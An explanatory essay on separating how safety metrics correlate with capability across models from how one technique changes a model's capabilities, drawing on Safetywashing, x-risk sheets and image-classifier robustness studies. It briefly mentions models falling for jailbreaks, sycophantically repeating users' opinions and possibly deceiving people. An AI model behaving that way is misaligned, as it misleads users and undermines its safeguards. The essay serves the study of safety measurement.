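# Safety metrics that rise with scale and safety techniques that advance capabilities

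## Two measurements that are easily confused

AI safety research is the part of machine learning concerned with keeping AI systems from causing harm through error, misuse or behaviour their developers did not intend. Researchers propose techniques and score them with metrics. A safety technique is a change to how developers train, edit or use a model, meant to make it safer. A safety metric is a score for a safety property, such as how often a model resists attempts to trick it into giving dangerous advice, or how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

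Many safety metrics go up as models get larger, even without any safety work. But how a metric varies with size across existing models doesn't determine how a particular technique changes one model's capabilities. A technique can improve a metric that rises with scale without making the model more capable. It can also make the model more capable while improving a metric that is unrelated to scale.

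### Models, training and benchmarks

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a small chunk of text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has many billions of them. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, a developer has the model predict an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. The result is a base model. Fine-tuning is further, shorter training on chosen examples or on feedback. Developers use it to turn a base model into a chat model that follows instructions.

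Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Where no published figure exists, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with ten billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens would then take about 6 × 10²² operations. Scaling means increasing parameters, training text and compute, usually together. It tends to raise a model's general capabilities, meaning how well it does on ordinary tasks of knowledge, reasoning and problem solving.

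Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find that extra compute in initial training still helps, but that improvements come increasingly from techniques developers apply afterwards, such as letting a model use more compute on each answer. Ranking recent models by capability therefore only roughly ranks them by size.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for turning a model's answers into a score. MMLU, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes how a community of researchers shares a benchmark, often ranks models on a leaderboard and treats the highest scorers as the state of the art. No single benchmark covers everything, so researchers combine many results into a single capability score for each model. Ren and colleagues use a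 weighted sum of twelve benchmarks.

### Correlation across many models

Give every model M a capability score C(M) and a safety score S(M), where a higher S always means safer. Over a set of n different models M₁, …, Mₙ, the capabilities correlation of the safety metric is

ρ(S, C) = the correlation, over i = 1, …, n, between S(Mᵢ) and C(Mᵢ).

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. It is positive when models with a higher C tend to have a higher S, negative when they tend to have a lower one, and near zero when there is no such tendency. Ren and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. To compute it, replace each score by its rank, take for each model the difference d between its two ranks and, if there are no ties, calculate

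ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose that five models, listed from least to most capable, have safety ranks 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. These differ from their capability ranks by 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the squared differences sum to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The value of ρ would be the same whether the safety scores ranged from 20 to 90 or from 71.0 to 71.4. A high ρ means that safety improves fairly consistently with capability, but not necessarily by much.

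The correlation also depends on which models are tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of what an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) did and labels each record safe or unsafe. The test's specificity score is the share of harmless records that the model labels harmless. Specificity had a rank correlation of 0.85 with MMLU over their first nine models, but only 0.16 over twenty. The twenty-model figure stayed between 0.04 and 0.32 when any one developer's models were left out, so no single developer accounts for the low correlation. However, all the models date from 2024 and 2025, and each took each test only once. The result also depends on the score used. Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success rates on harmless and unsafe records, correlated with MMLU at 0.71 over the same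 twenty models.

*PropensityBench* (2025), another test of behaviour, also reports only a weak correlation between its score for a model's inclination to behave unsafely and the model's rating on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

Even a high and stable correlation does not show what causes it. adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) summarised their study in a post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. A commenter objected that more capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety work, which could produce the correlation even if capability had no effect. adamk agreed that the correlations do not establish a causal link and that they depend on the choice of models, but maintained that they are a practical starting point for guessing which safety problems will persist as models grow.

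### The effect of one technique on one model

Now hold the model fixed and change one thing. Let M be a model, T a technique, and M+T the same model with the technique added and everything else as before. The effect of T on M is a pair of changes:

ΔS = S(M+T) − S(M)

ΔC = C(M+T) − C(M)

ΔC is the effect of technique T on capabilities. Researchers measure it with an ablation, which compares a system with and without one component. Here, the two versions of the model have the same size, data and compute, so a difference between them comes from T or from chance variation between runs.

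In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) illustrate the two measurements with a researcher who wants to improve model A's safety score. Model B has a better score than A and the same general capabilities, so the change in safety score (ΔS) is positive and the change in capabilities (ΔC) is zero. Model C improves on A in both. They call model C's added capability a capabilities externality because it is a side effect of work on the safety metric.

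Both measurements can vary with the starting model. A technique that reduces a small model's accuracy may have no effect on a large model's accuracy, or even improve it, so a capability effect found on one model needs checking on others.

Comparing two products from the same company cannot replace an ablation. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test about human rights in people's everyday lives, contains several such comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. The models differ in more ways than an outsider can list, so these differences can't be attributed to a single T, as a ΔC and a ΔS would be. The comparison does support a narrower point, that a more capable model in the same family need not be safer.

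Reports on safety techniques often cover only one of ΔS and ΔC. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, concludes that safety fine-tuning reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than general scaling would predict. This result is encouraging about ΔS but does not establish ΔC, since fine-tuning can also make a model better or worse at ordinary work.

### Why the capability effect matters

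Greater capability can reduce some risks and increase others. The AI Safety Book's page *Safety and General Capabilities* gives the example of a more capable language model, which is better at avoiding harmful or unhelpful answers but may also be better at deceiving people. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* compares GPT-5 with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. GPT-5 may count as less safe because it is capable enough to help with weapon design and GPT-2 is not.

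A technique with a positive ΔS and a positive ΔC may reduce one danger and add to others, and a researcher who reports only the safety metric has not shown which effect is larger. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety research to improve safety beyond what would have happened by default. Ren and colleagues call this differential safety progress, and they call presenting a gain in capabilities as progress on safety "safetywashing". Hendrycks and Mazeika argue for a division of labour because plenty of other people are already making models stronger, not because they think capabilities are bad in themselves.

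Some researchers reply that they need stronger models to study long-term safety problems at all. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that research on many neglected problems can proceed without stronger models, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to supply the capabilities. I find their second point more convincing, because some failures may appear only in strong models, but others are likely to build those models anyway.

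Another reply is that if safety researchers are a small part of the field, and only some of their work makes models stronger, they speed up progress only a little compared with everyone else. That may well be right, and it affects how much weight a given ΔC deserves, but measuring ΔC is a separate task.

### Four combinations

A metric may or may not rise with capability across models, and a technique may or may not make the model it is applied to more capable. All four combinations are possible. The correlations in the table come from Ren and colleagues, who count anything below 0.40 as low.

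| | The technique raises general capabilities | The technique does not raise them |
|---|---|---|
| **The metric rises with capability across models** | Metric: accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that researchers use in experiments on supervising AI (0.78). Technique: step-by-step supervision, which gives a model feedback on each step of its reasoning and serves to improve its mathematics. | Metric: the Brier score, which measures the error in a model's probability estimates (0.96, with accuracy on MMLU as the measure of capability). Technique: temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence and leaves its top-ranked answer as it was. |
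| **The metric does not rise with capability across models** | Metric: resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules (−0.28 to −0.43 on three tests). *Hypothetical* technique: training a model to reason at length about every request, which helps it to spot tricks and also makes it better at mathematics. | Metric: WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for making weapons or mounting cyberattacks, on which knowing less earns a higher safety score (−0.81 to −0.88). Technique: removal of hazardous knowledge, which aims to delete that knowledge and spare the rest. |

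Someone who knows only that a metric belongs in the top row cannot tell which column a technique belongs in, and knowing the column does not settle the row. A little algebra makes the reason plain. Suppose, as a simplification, that a safety score has two parts:

S = αC + u

Here α is the amount by which the score rises with each point of capability, and u stands for everything else that affects it. For a technique that leaves α alone,

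ΔS = αΔC + Δu.

Suppose five models have capability scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, α is 1, and u differs between them by at most a few points. Their safety ranking then matches their capability ranking exactly, and ρ is 1. If a technique adds 8 points to the middle model's u and changes nothing else, the model's safety score rises from about 30 to about 38 while its capability score stays at 30. The correlation was perfect because u happened to vary little among the five models, and it does not limit how much a technique can change u.

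Anomaly detection, the task of noticing inputs unlike those in the training data, is a real example of this pattern. Hendrycks and Mazeika plot how well image classifiers detect anomalies against their accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Among ordinary classifiers, the more accurate ones also tend to be better at detecting anomalies. However, detection could be improved without substantially raising accuracy, and a method that raised accuracy left detection no better than expected for a classifier of that accuracy.

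But the same algebra also implies that if nobody knows how to change u for some metric, the only way to raise S is to raise C. A high correlation is then good reason to suspect that a technique that improves the metric has made the model more capable. Whether a technique can change u depends on the metric and the technique, and a correlation computed over finished models can't settle this. The question is therefore when a safety metric's correlation with capabilities is evidence of how a technique affects capabilities.

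## Image classifiers: judging a technique against the trend line

Research on image classifiers offers an early and unusually clean answer to that question, because the scores are plain accuracies and researchers can compare hundreds of finished models. An image classifier is a program that gives a photograph one label from a fixed list, such as "payphone" or "rocking chair". Its accuracy is the share of photographs it labels correctly. Accuracy usually falls when the photographs come from a new source, even if people find them no harder to label. Researchers call a change between the training data and later data a distribution shift, and a classifier is robust if it performs well despite one. This matters to a hospital that uses a classifier to read scans, for example, because its scanner may differ from the one that produced the training images.

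### A line through 78 classifiers

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran 204 ready-trained ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions, about a billion predictions in all. They describe 78 standard classifiers, which learned from the usual ImageNet training set with no special attention to robustness. Another 86 came with some technique meant to add robustness, and 30 had learned from far more data. (The three counts add up to 194, so the breakdown leaves out ten models.)

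Many of the test conditions were synthetic shifts, made by altering existing photographs with noise, blur, artificial fog or adversarial perturbations (tiny pixel changes computed to cause a mistake). Seven were natural shifts, made of unaltered photographs. One of these, ImageNetV2, came from repeating the procedure that produced the original ImageNet test set. Another, ObjectNet, shows household objects against random backgrounds and from odd angles. Two more test whether a classifier stays correct across neighbouring video frames that look almost the same to a person.

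Every standard classifier did worse on ImageNetV2 than on the ordinary test, but its accuracy on the ordinary test predicted its ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly. A line fitted through the standard models had an r² (the share of the variation in accuracy on the shifted test that the line accounts for) of 1.00. The r² was 0.95 on ObjectNet and one of the video datasets, and 0.83 on the other video dataset.

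A team that adds a technique and reports higher accuracy on ImageNetV2 may therefore only have built a better classifier. Taori and colleagues found that this explained many claimed gains in robustness, including those from new architectures (layouts of a model's computations). *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers under gradually increasing disturbances, found a similar pattern for model size. Larger versions of one classifier lost less accuracy under shift, but *CNS-Bench* used a partial correlation to control for ordinary accuracy and attributed the gain to the larger models' better ordinary accuracy, not to their extra parameters.

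The straight line is an observed pattern and does not hold for every test. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 classifier had got wrong. Models weaker than that ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while above that level each extra point of ImageNet accuracy came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore had to fit the trend in two pieces.

### Effective and relative robustness

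Suppose that one classifier scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, and another scores 90% and 76%. The 90% classifier is slightly better on shifted photographs, but it loses 14 points to the shift where the other loses 5. Taori and colleagues use this example to argue that a ranking by shifted accuracy mixes robustness with general skill. To separate them, they define a baseline β(x), the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model whose ordinary accuracy is x. The effective robustness of a model f is its height above that baseline:

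ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test, and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test. This ρ describes a single model and is unrelated to the correlation ρ(S, C) across models. A standard classifier is on the trend line, so its ρ is about zero.

Their other measure, relative robustness, applies to a model f′ that someone has made by adding a technique to f:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

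If shifted accuracy is the safety metric and ordinary accuracy is the proxy for capability, then τ is the ΔS of the previous section, and ΔC is acc₁(f′) − acc₁(f).

An invented example shows why a technique needs both ρ and τ to be positive. Suppose the trend line is acc₂ = acc₁ − 14, and a classifier on that line scores 70 on ordinary photographs and 56 on shifted ones. Three teams each apply a different technique to this classifier.

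| | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Line predicts | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting classifier | 70 | 56 | 56 | 0 | |
| With technique A | 70 | 61 | 56 | 5 | 5 |
| With technique B | 76 | 62 | 62 | 0 | 6 |
| With technique C | 62 | 54 | 48 | 6 | −2 |

Technique A improved the classifier's accuracy on shifted photographs without changing its ordinary accuracy. Technique B improved both, and its six-point gain on shifted photographs is what the trend line predicts for any classifier that scores 76 on the ordinary test. Technique C narrowed the gap between the two tests from 14 points to 8, but only by making the classifier worse on both.

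A team that reports only shifted accuracy would rank B above A, and one that reports only ρ would put C first, although anyone using the classifier would be better off without C. Requiring τ > 0 rules out C, and requiring ρ > 0 rules out B.

The two measures are linked. Writing out both definitions and rearranging gives

τ(f′) = [ρ(f′) − ρ(f)] + [β(acc₁(f′)) − β(acc₁(f))]

The change in ρ is movement off the line, and the change in β is movement along it. Their sum is 5 + 0 for technique A, 0 + 6 for B and 6 − 8 for C. The formula also guards against crediting a technique for the starting classifier's height above the line, which is an easy mistake to make with real models. If the starting and finished classifiers both sit four points above the line, the technique has added nothing to ρ, however good the finished model looks on the plot.

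Real trend lines are not quite straight in percentage points. Taori and colleagues fit theirs after a logit transformation, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The baseline is then

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

where expit is the inverse of logit and w and b come from a linear regression. In the invented example, a curve of this kind with w = 1 that passes through 70/56 predicts 63.3 at an ordinary accuracy of 76 and 47.1 at 62. Technique B's ρ drops from 0 to −1.3 and technique C's rises from 6 to 6.9. That hardly matters for effects of five or six points, but many of the measured effects are closer to one or two.

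### Which techniques left the line

Very few classifiers were above the trend line. On natural shifts between datasets, the main accurate classifiers above it were trained on much more data than ImageNet contains, and the gap was small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes of image was 2.1 points above the line (ρ = 2.1), and an EfficientNet-L2 that used 300 million extra images was 1.1 points above it. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images was 0.23 points below it.

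Training on more data of the same kind did not improve ρ. When Taori and colleagues trained classifiers on subsets of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second of the data, accuracy fell as the subsets shrank, but the models stayed on the trend line. Scaling the data here moved models along the line, as technique B does.

Adversarial training is a real counterpart of technique C. It trains a classifier on images altered to make it fail, and is the standard defence against adversarial perturbations. On the two video tests, adversarially trained models had an average ρ of 6.7 and 4.9 points. Their average τ, for ResNet-50 models, was −8.5 and −0.7 points. They were more consistent from frame to frame than their ordinary accuracy would suggest, but on average scored lower under the shift than classifiers without the technique.

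Robust classifiers are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares 98 robust classifiers with the best ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The robust models score 12.01 points lower on average, and the ten most robust score 5.85 points lower. Some of that gap may come from differences in architecture or training recipe, since the comparison is with the best ordinary model, not the same model without the defence.

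Whether adversarial training improves robustness can also depend on the test. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, one model that combines it with a change to the architecture reached a ρ of 22.7 and a τ of 5.7. Robustness to synthetic changes also did not predict robustness to natural ones well. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Taori and colleagues add that adversarial examples still deserve study as a security problem.

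Passing both tests has not become routine in later work. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned pretrained classifiers on only a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of images. Techniques that had looked good with full datasets often failed to produce both a positive ρ and a positive τ.

### From accuracy to general capabilities

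Hendrycks and Mazeika drew the same plot with general capabilities on the horizontal axis. Their three models are lettered differently from the techniques in the table above. Technique A produces something like their model B, technique B produces something like their model C, and technique C has no counterpart in their figure.

The larger difference is in how each group views the horizontal axis. Taori and colleagues treat ordinary accuracy as desirable but as a confounder when measuring robustness. Hendrycks and Mazeika regard greater capability as a mixed blessing. They draw on the distinction between intellectual and moral virtues, since a knowledgeable, quick-witted agent need not be honest or kind.

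So the two papers would judge some techniques differently. A technique D that moves the starting classifier from 70/56 to 76/67 would have a ρ of 5 and a τ of 11, so it would pass both 2020 tests and beat technique A on τ. By the 2022 standard, it would improve the balance between safety and capabilities, but it would also have a capability externality of six points. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that it is more cautious to avoid such externalities altogether, which favours technique A. Since A and D have the same effective robustness (ρ), researchers also have to report the change in ordinary accuracy to show whether a technique made the model more capable.

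Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers first measure how much their method improves its safety metric. To see whether the method can also be used to increase general capabilities, researchers should then measure its effect on measures that correlate with them, such as ImageNet accuracy or reward in Atari games.

The words "can be used" cover more than the capability effect of the version in the paper. A method may reduce capabilities where its inventors tried it and improve them elsewhere. Adversarial training is again an example. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that it lowers a classifier's accuracy on ordinary images and makes training take considerably more compute, but that other researchers have used it to improve the overall performance of pretrained language models. Nobody can try a method in every setting, so in practice the second step covers only a few tasks and gives a lower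 limit on how much the method could improve capabilities.

Hendrycks and Mazeika list twelve problems on which they think safety researchers can move models off the trend line, including anomaly detection, honesty and detecting hidden functions in models. They describe one entry, AI that helps political leaders make better decisions, as tentative, and would rate it lower if its capability externalities proved hard to avoid.

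One objection to avoiding capability externalities is that a team with unusually good motives should advance capabilities as fast as it can, to build strong AI before less careful rivals do. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that no team can count on keeping a large lead over the whole field, and that even a secure lead might reduce risk less than spending the same resources on safety. The first point is stronger. The second is plausible, but they offer no estimate for it.

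They also mention improving a "safety-capabilities ratio" but give no formula. Taken literally, a ratio would be a bad guide. In the invented example, technique B only moved the classifier along the trend line, yet its shifted accuracy divided by its ordinary accuracy rose from 56/70, or 0.80, to 62/76, or about 0.82.

The choice of robustness measure can reverse a result. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) studies vision models that learn by imitating another model. Robustness rises steadily in later checkpoints (versions saved further into the process) when measured as a ratio, with a correlation of 0.978, but falls when measured as height above a trend line, with correlations between −0.56 and −0.85 depending on which models set the line. The later checkpoints gain accuracy under shift, but more slowly than the trend across models predicts from their gains in ordinary accuracy.

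### Risk sheets

To make reporting a habit, Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that researchers attach a questionnaire to their papers, which they call an x-risk sheet. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.) It has fifteen questions, and six concern the balance between safety and capabilities:

- how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities
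- in what way it might hasten general capabilities or the onset of existential risks
- whether it advances tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on
- whether it helps with general goals such as reasoning, planning, efficiency or helpfulness
- whether general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the skill in question among people
- whether the safety gain comes along with, or as a result of, a gain in capabilities.

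Hendrycks and Mazeika fill in the sheet for five papers as examples, and the specific answers are the most useful. One of the papers introduces Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games in which researchers score how morally an AI agent behaves. On its sheet, they disclose that the team sped up a widely used software library to run the experiments, which also helps capabilities research. They judge the effect small because other tools already gave similar speedups.

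In another part of the form, the sheet for adversarial training has a tick beside the question of whether the approach trades off strongly against capabilities or economic value. Technique C would get the same tick. A tick there means that companies under competitive pressure may not adopt the method.

A sheet is weak evidence about a capability effect, though. Apart from a few written answers, it consists of boxes to tick, and it doesn't require researchers to run the model with and without the technique. The people who fill it in also have an interest in the answer. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves worked on the Jiminy Cricket paper and on another of the five examples. They do say that no single answer is enough to determine whether a project reduces risk. The question about human cognitive ability is also about a correlation across people, which has the same limits as a correlation across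 models.

### Anomaly detection and a trend that bends

Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted AUROC, the usual score for anomaly detection, against ImageNet accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen anomalous image as more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

Detection can improve without any gain in accuracy, because many detectors are post-hoc, meaning that they work on a finished classifier. The simplest uses the probability the classifier assigns to its most likely label and treats a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar image. Others measure how far the image lies from the training images in the classifier's internal representation. Since these detectors don't change the classifier, replacing one with a better one raises the AUROC and leaves accuracy the same, however strongly the two are correlated across classifiers.

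Outlier Exposure, the other paper by Hendrycks and Mazeika among their five examples, trains a detector on many varied anomalies, which makes it better at spotting kinds of anomaly it has never seen. They think this might help capabilities through active learning, in which a model's uncertainty is used to choose which examples people should label next. They consider that a remote risk, since active learning was not a powerful technique at the time and had exchanged little with anomaly detection.

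In more recent measurements, detection does not consistently improve with accuracy. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 classifiers, which were trained on the same ImageNet images with different recipes, using eight sets of anomalous images. Up to the original ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.19%, detection improved with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that accuracy the correlation was −0.082, and over all 56 models it was 0.04.

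Most of the classifiers in the rising part had gone through adversarial training, which lowers accuracy and changes how confidently a classifier separates its labels. The rise may therefore reflect adversarial training more than any general benefit of accuracy. The falling part included classifiers trained with recipes such as MixUp, which blends pairs of training images. These recipes made the classifiers more accurate but squeezed their internal representations together, which made ordinary and anomalous images harder to tell apart. The recipes therefore have a positive ΔC and a negative ΔS.

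Krumpl and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed the bend because they compared different architectures, left out many training recipes or tried few detectors. The decline was pronounced for some detectors and absent for at least one. Because the experiment used only one architecture, it can't show what happens as models grow, but it does show that a line fitted mostly to weaker classifiers would overestimate detection performance for the most accurate ones.

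### Which models set the line

The baseline β depends on which models are used to fit it, and the dispute over CLIP shows how much this choice can matter. CLIP is a model trained on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web, without hand-made labels. Most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, but CLIP models lose about 6. Learning from language seemed to have produced the robustness that years of other techniques had not.

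*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested that explanation against four others. Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr captions of 463,622 ImageNet images, then trained models on the same images with either the captions or the usual labels. The caption-trained models fell on roughly the same line as the ordinary classifiers. Large gains in ρ came only from changing the training images, and Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust because its training images are more varied.

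In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), Shi, Carlini and colleagues then questioned whether there was a gain to explain. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models were above the trend line when ImageNet was the ordinary test, but the ImageNet models were above it when the ordinary test was made from YFCC. A model tends to score lower on an ordinary test that does not match its training data, so the line predicts too low a score for it under distribution shift, and the model appears robust.

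Their remedy is to use an ordinary test for each kind of training data and predict shifted accuracy from both:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

Replacing the line with a plane reduced the average ρ over four shifts from 5.96 points to 0.00 for models trained on LAION, another captioned collection, and from 2.59 to 0.77 for YFCC models. The plane also predicted much better, with r² rising from 0.216 to 0.982 for the comparison with LAION models on ImageNet-R.

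These results are largely compatible with those of Fang and colleagues, since both papers trace CLIP's apparent advantage to its data. They differ over whether to count that advantage as robustness. If varied training images make a classifier robust, then subtracting its accuracy on varied images may remove part of the robustness one wanted to measure. But a model that has already seen many sketches is hardly coping with something unfamiliar when it labels another. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that with very large training sets it becomes unclear whether the "shifted" tests are still shifted. Their method also requires knowing each model's training data, so it can't be used on models whose data is private.

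Other researchers have handled the problem by making different initial choices. Singh and colleagues leave CLIP out of their standard models and count it as an intervention, because it has no clear set of ordinary training datasets. Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, compare more than 650 models with very different training data and do not use a fitted line. They mainly report average accuracy over several shifts, which has the original difficulty that it does not distinguish technique A from technique B. To compensate, they run separate experiments that change one ingredient of training at a time.

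Fitting a trend line also requires models that differ in ordinary accuracy. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) looks at models that classify blood cells, all of which score between 0.98 and 0.997 on the ordinary test. These scores are so close together that the slope of the line is nearly arbitrary, and a model's height above it means little.

A doubtful baseline matters only for techniques that change ordinary accuracy. If a technique leaves ordinary accuracy exactly where it was, β(acc₁) is the same before and after, so the change in ρ equals τ for every possible line. Technique A gains five points whichever models are used as the standard. The choice of line matters for techniques like B, C and D because it determines how much of the change would be expected from the shift in ordinary accuracy alone. With two ordinary tests, as Shi and colleagues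 use, the choice of line is irrelevant only if accuracy stays the same on both.

This makes a result of no measured change in ordinary accuracy very valuable, but such a result is easy to get when the test leaves little room for improvement. In a further experiment in the blood-cell paper, the researchers fine-tuned a general image model on pictures from one scanner. Its score rose from 0.497 to 0.778 on that scanner and from 0.614 to 0.761 on a scanner it had not seen, while its score on the ordinary test barely moved, from 0.987 to 0.982. The formulas class this as technique A, a large gain under shift with no change in ordinary skill, although the ordinary test had almost no room left for improvement and the gain on the unseen scanner suggests that the model had become better at blood cells in general.

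## The 2024 study of safety benchmarks and what its correlations show

Accuracy on ImageNet is a standard measure of capability for image classifiers. Language models have no equivalent because they answer exam questions, solve arithmetic problems and complete sentences, and a model that does well at one of these tasks may be weaker at another. Ren and colleagues therefore had to build a single measure of capability before they could ask which safety metrics rise with it. The team, which included Hendrycks and Mazeika, describes the pair's 2022 paper as a philosophical discussion with narrow empirical analysis. The 2024 study widens the analysis to dozens of models.

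### Building a capability score

The method starts from a matrix B with a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark, where Bᵢⱼ is the score of model i on benchmark j. The twelve benchmarks include MMLU, GSM8K (school maths word problems), MedQA (medical exam questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the sensible ending for a short passage). The team analysed 27 base models and 26 chat models separately. The chat models range from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, one of the larger open models of the time.

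Raw scores on different benchmarks aren't comparable, because 60% may be excellent on one and poor on another. The team therefore subtracts each benchmark's mean from its scores and divides by the standard deviation. Each benchmark's scores then have mean 0 and variance 1, so a score of 1 means the model scored one standard deviation above the mean.

Next they reduce each model's twelve numbers to one. They use the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. (The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always win.) Model i's capability score is

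C(Mᵢ) = w₁Bᵢ₁ + w₂Bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂Bᵢ₁₂

The more closely a benchmark's scores track those of the other benchmarks, the larger its weight. A reader of the post by adamk and colleagues asked why they hadn't just averaged the benchmarks. adamk answered that their weights favour benchmarks that better distinguish between models, but suspected that a plain average would give very similar results.

With two benchmarks whose correlation r is positive, both weights are 1/√2, so a model with normalised scores of 1.0 and 0.5 gets (1.0 + 0.5)/√2, or about 1.06. The variance of this score across models is 1 + r, out of a total variance of 2, so the component accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variation. That is 90% when r is 0.8, and it falls towards 50% as r approaches zero. For b benchmarks that all correlate with each other at r, the component accounts for (1 + (b − 1)r)/b of the variation.

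Ren and colleagues report that the component accounts for 70.8% of the variance among chat models and 78.3% among base models. They also report an average correlation of 0.675 between capability benchmarks for chat models. Putting r = 0.675 and b = 12 into the formula gives 70%, which agrees with the reported 70.8%. The high correlation and the large share of variance both mean that the twelve benchmarks rank the models in much the same way. The remaining 29% of the variance among chat models is real variation that the score leaves out, such as a model being unusually good at maths for its general level.

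On this scale Mixtral 8x22B scores 4.85, Llama-3 8B scores 1.10 and the small Qwen scores −7.56. The twelve normalised columns have a total variance of 12, and the component accounts for 8.5 of this, so one standard deviation is about 2.9 and Mixtral is about 1.7 standard deviations above average. The scores measure only a model's position relative to this group, so adding or removing models would change every score.

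The team then expressed every safety metric so that a higher score means a safer model, for example by replacing the share of attacks that succeeded with the share that failed. They calculated each metric's rank correlation with the capability score and with training compute, which they knew or could estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models.

The compute figures are a useful check because they don't come from benchmarks. A safety metric might correlate with the capability score only because both rely on multiple-choice questions, but that can't explain a correlation with compute, which is a count of arithmetic operations. Compute and the capability score ranked base models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.965. But compute also tends to be higher for newer models and for developers with larger budgets, so the check doesn't rule out every other explanation.

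### The correlations

As a reference point for a high correlation, Ren and colleagues cite the 0.815 correlation between maths scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams. Their cutoff for a low correlation is 0.40. The table gives their main results for chat models.

| Safety metric | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
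| MT-Bench | Another model rates its conversation highly | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Chatbot Arena | People prefer its answers | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It does little harm when playing text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | It avoids stereotypes when a passage leaves the answer open | −0.37 | −0.18 |
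| BBQ, disambiguated questions | It answers correctly when the passage settles the matter | 0.77 | |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| GPQA | It answers graduate-level science questions | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| QuALITY | It answers questions about long texts | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Brier score | Its probabilities are accurate | 0.96 (with MMLU accuracy) | |
| RMS calibration error | Its confidence matches its accuracy | 0.20 (with MMLU accuracy) | |
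| ANLI | It copes with questions written to fool older models | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Three jailbreak tests | It resists tricks | −0.28 to −0.43 | −0.09 to −0.23 |
| WMDP, three subjects | It lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.81 to −0.88 | −0.83 to −0.91 |

Around half of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability, and plausible arguments did not reliably predict which ones. The study gave arguments for and against working on most areas, then measured the correlations. On adversarial robustness, for example, one can argue that a more intelligent model won't fall for tricks, or that attackers improve as fast as defenders. The data support each argument for some tests. Stronger models found questions written to fool older models easy, but they were no better at resisting jailbreaks. In vision models, ImageNet-A scores correlate with ordinary accuracy at 0.98, but resistance to pixel-level attacks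 correlates at −0.42 among 63 adversarially trained classifiers.

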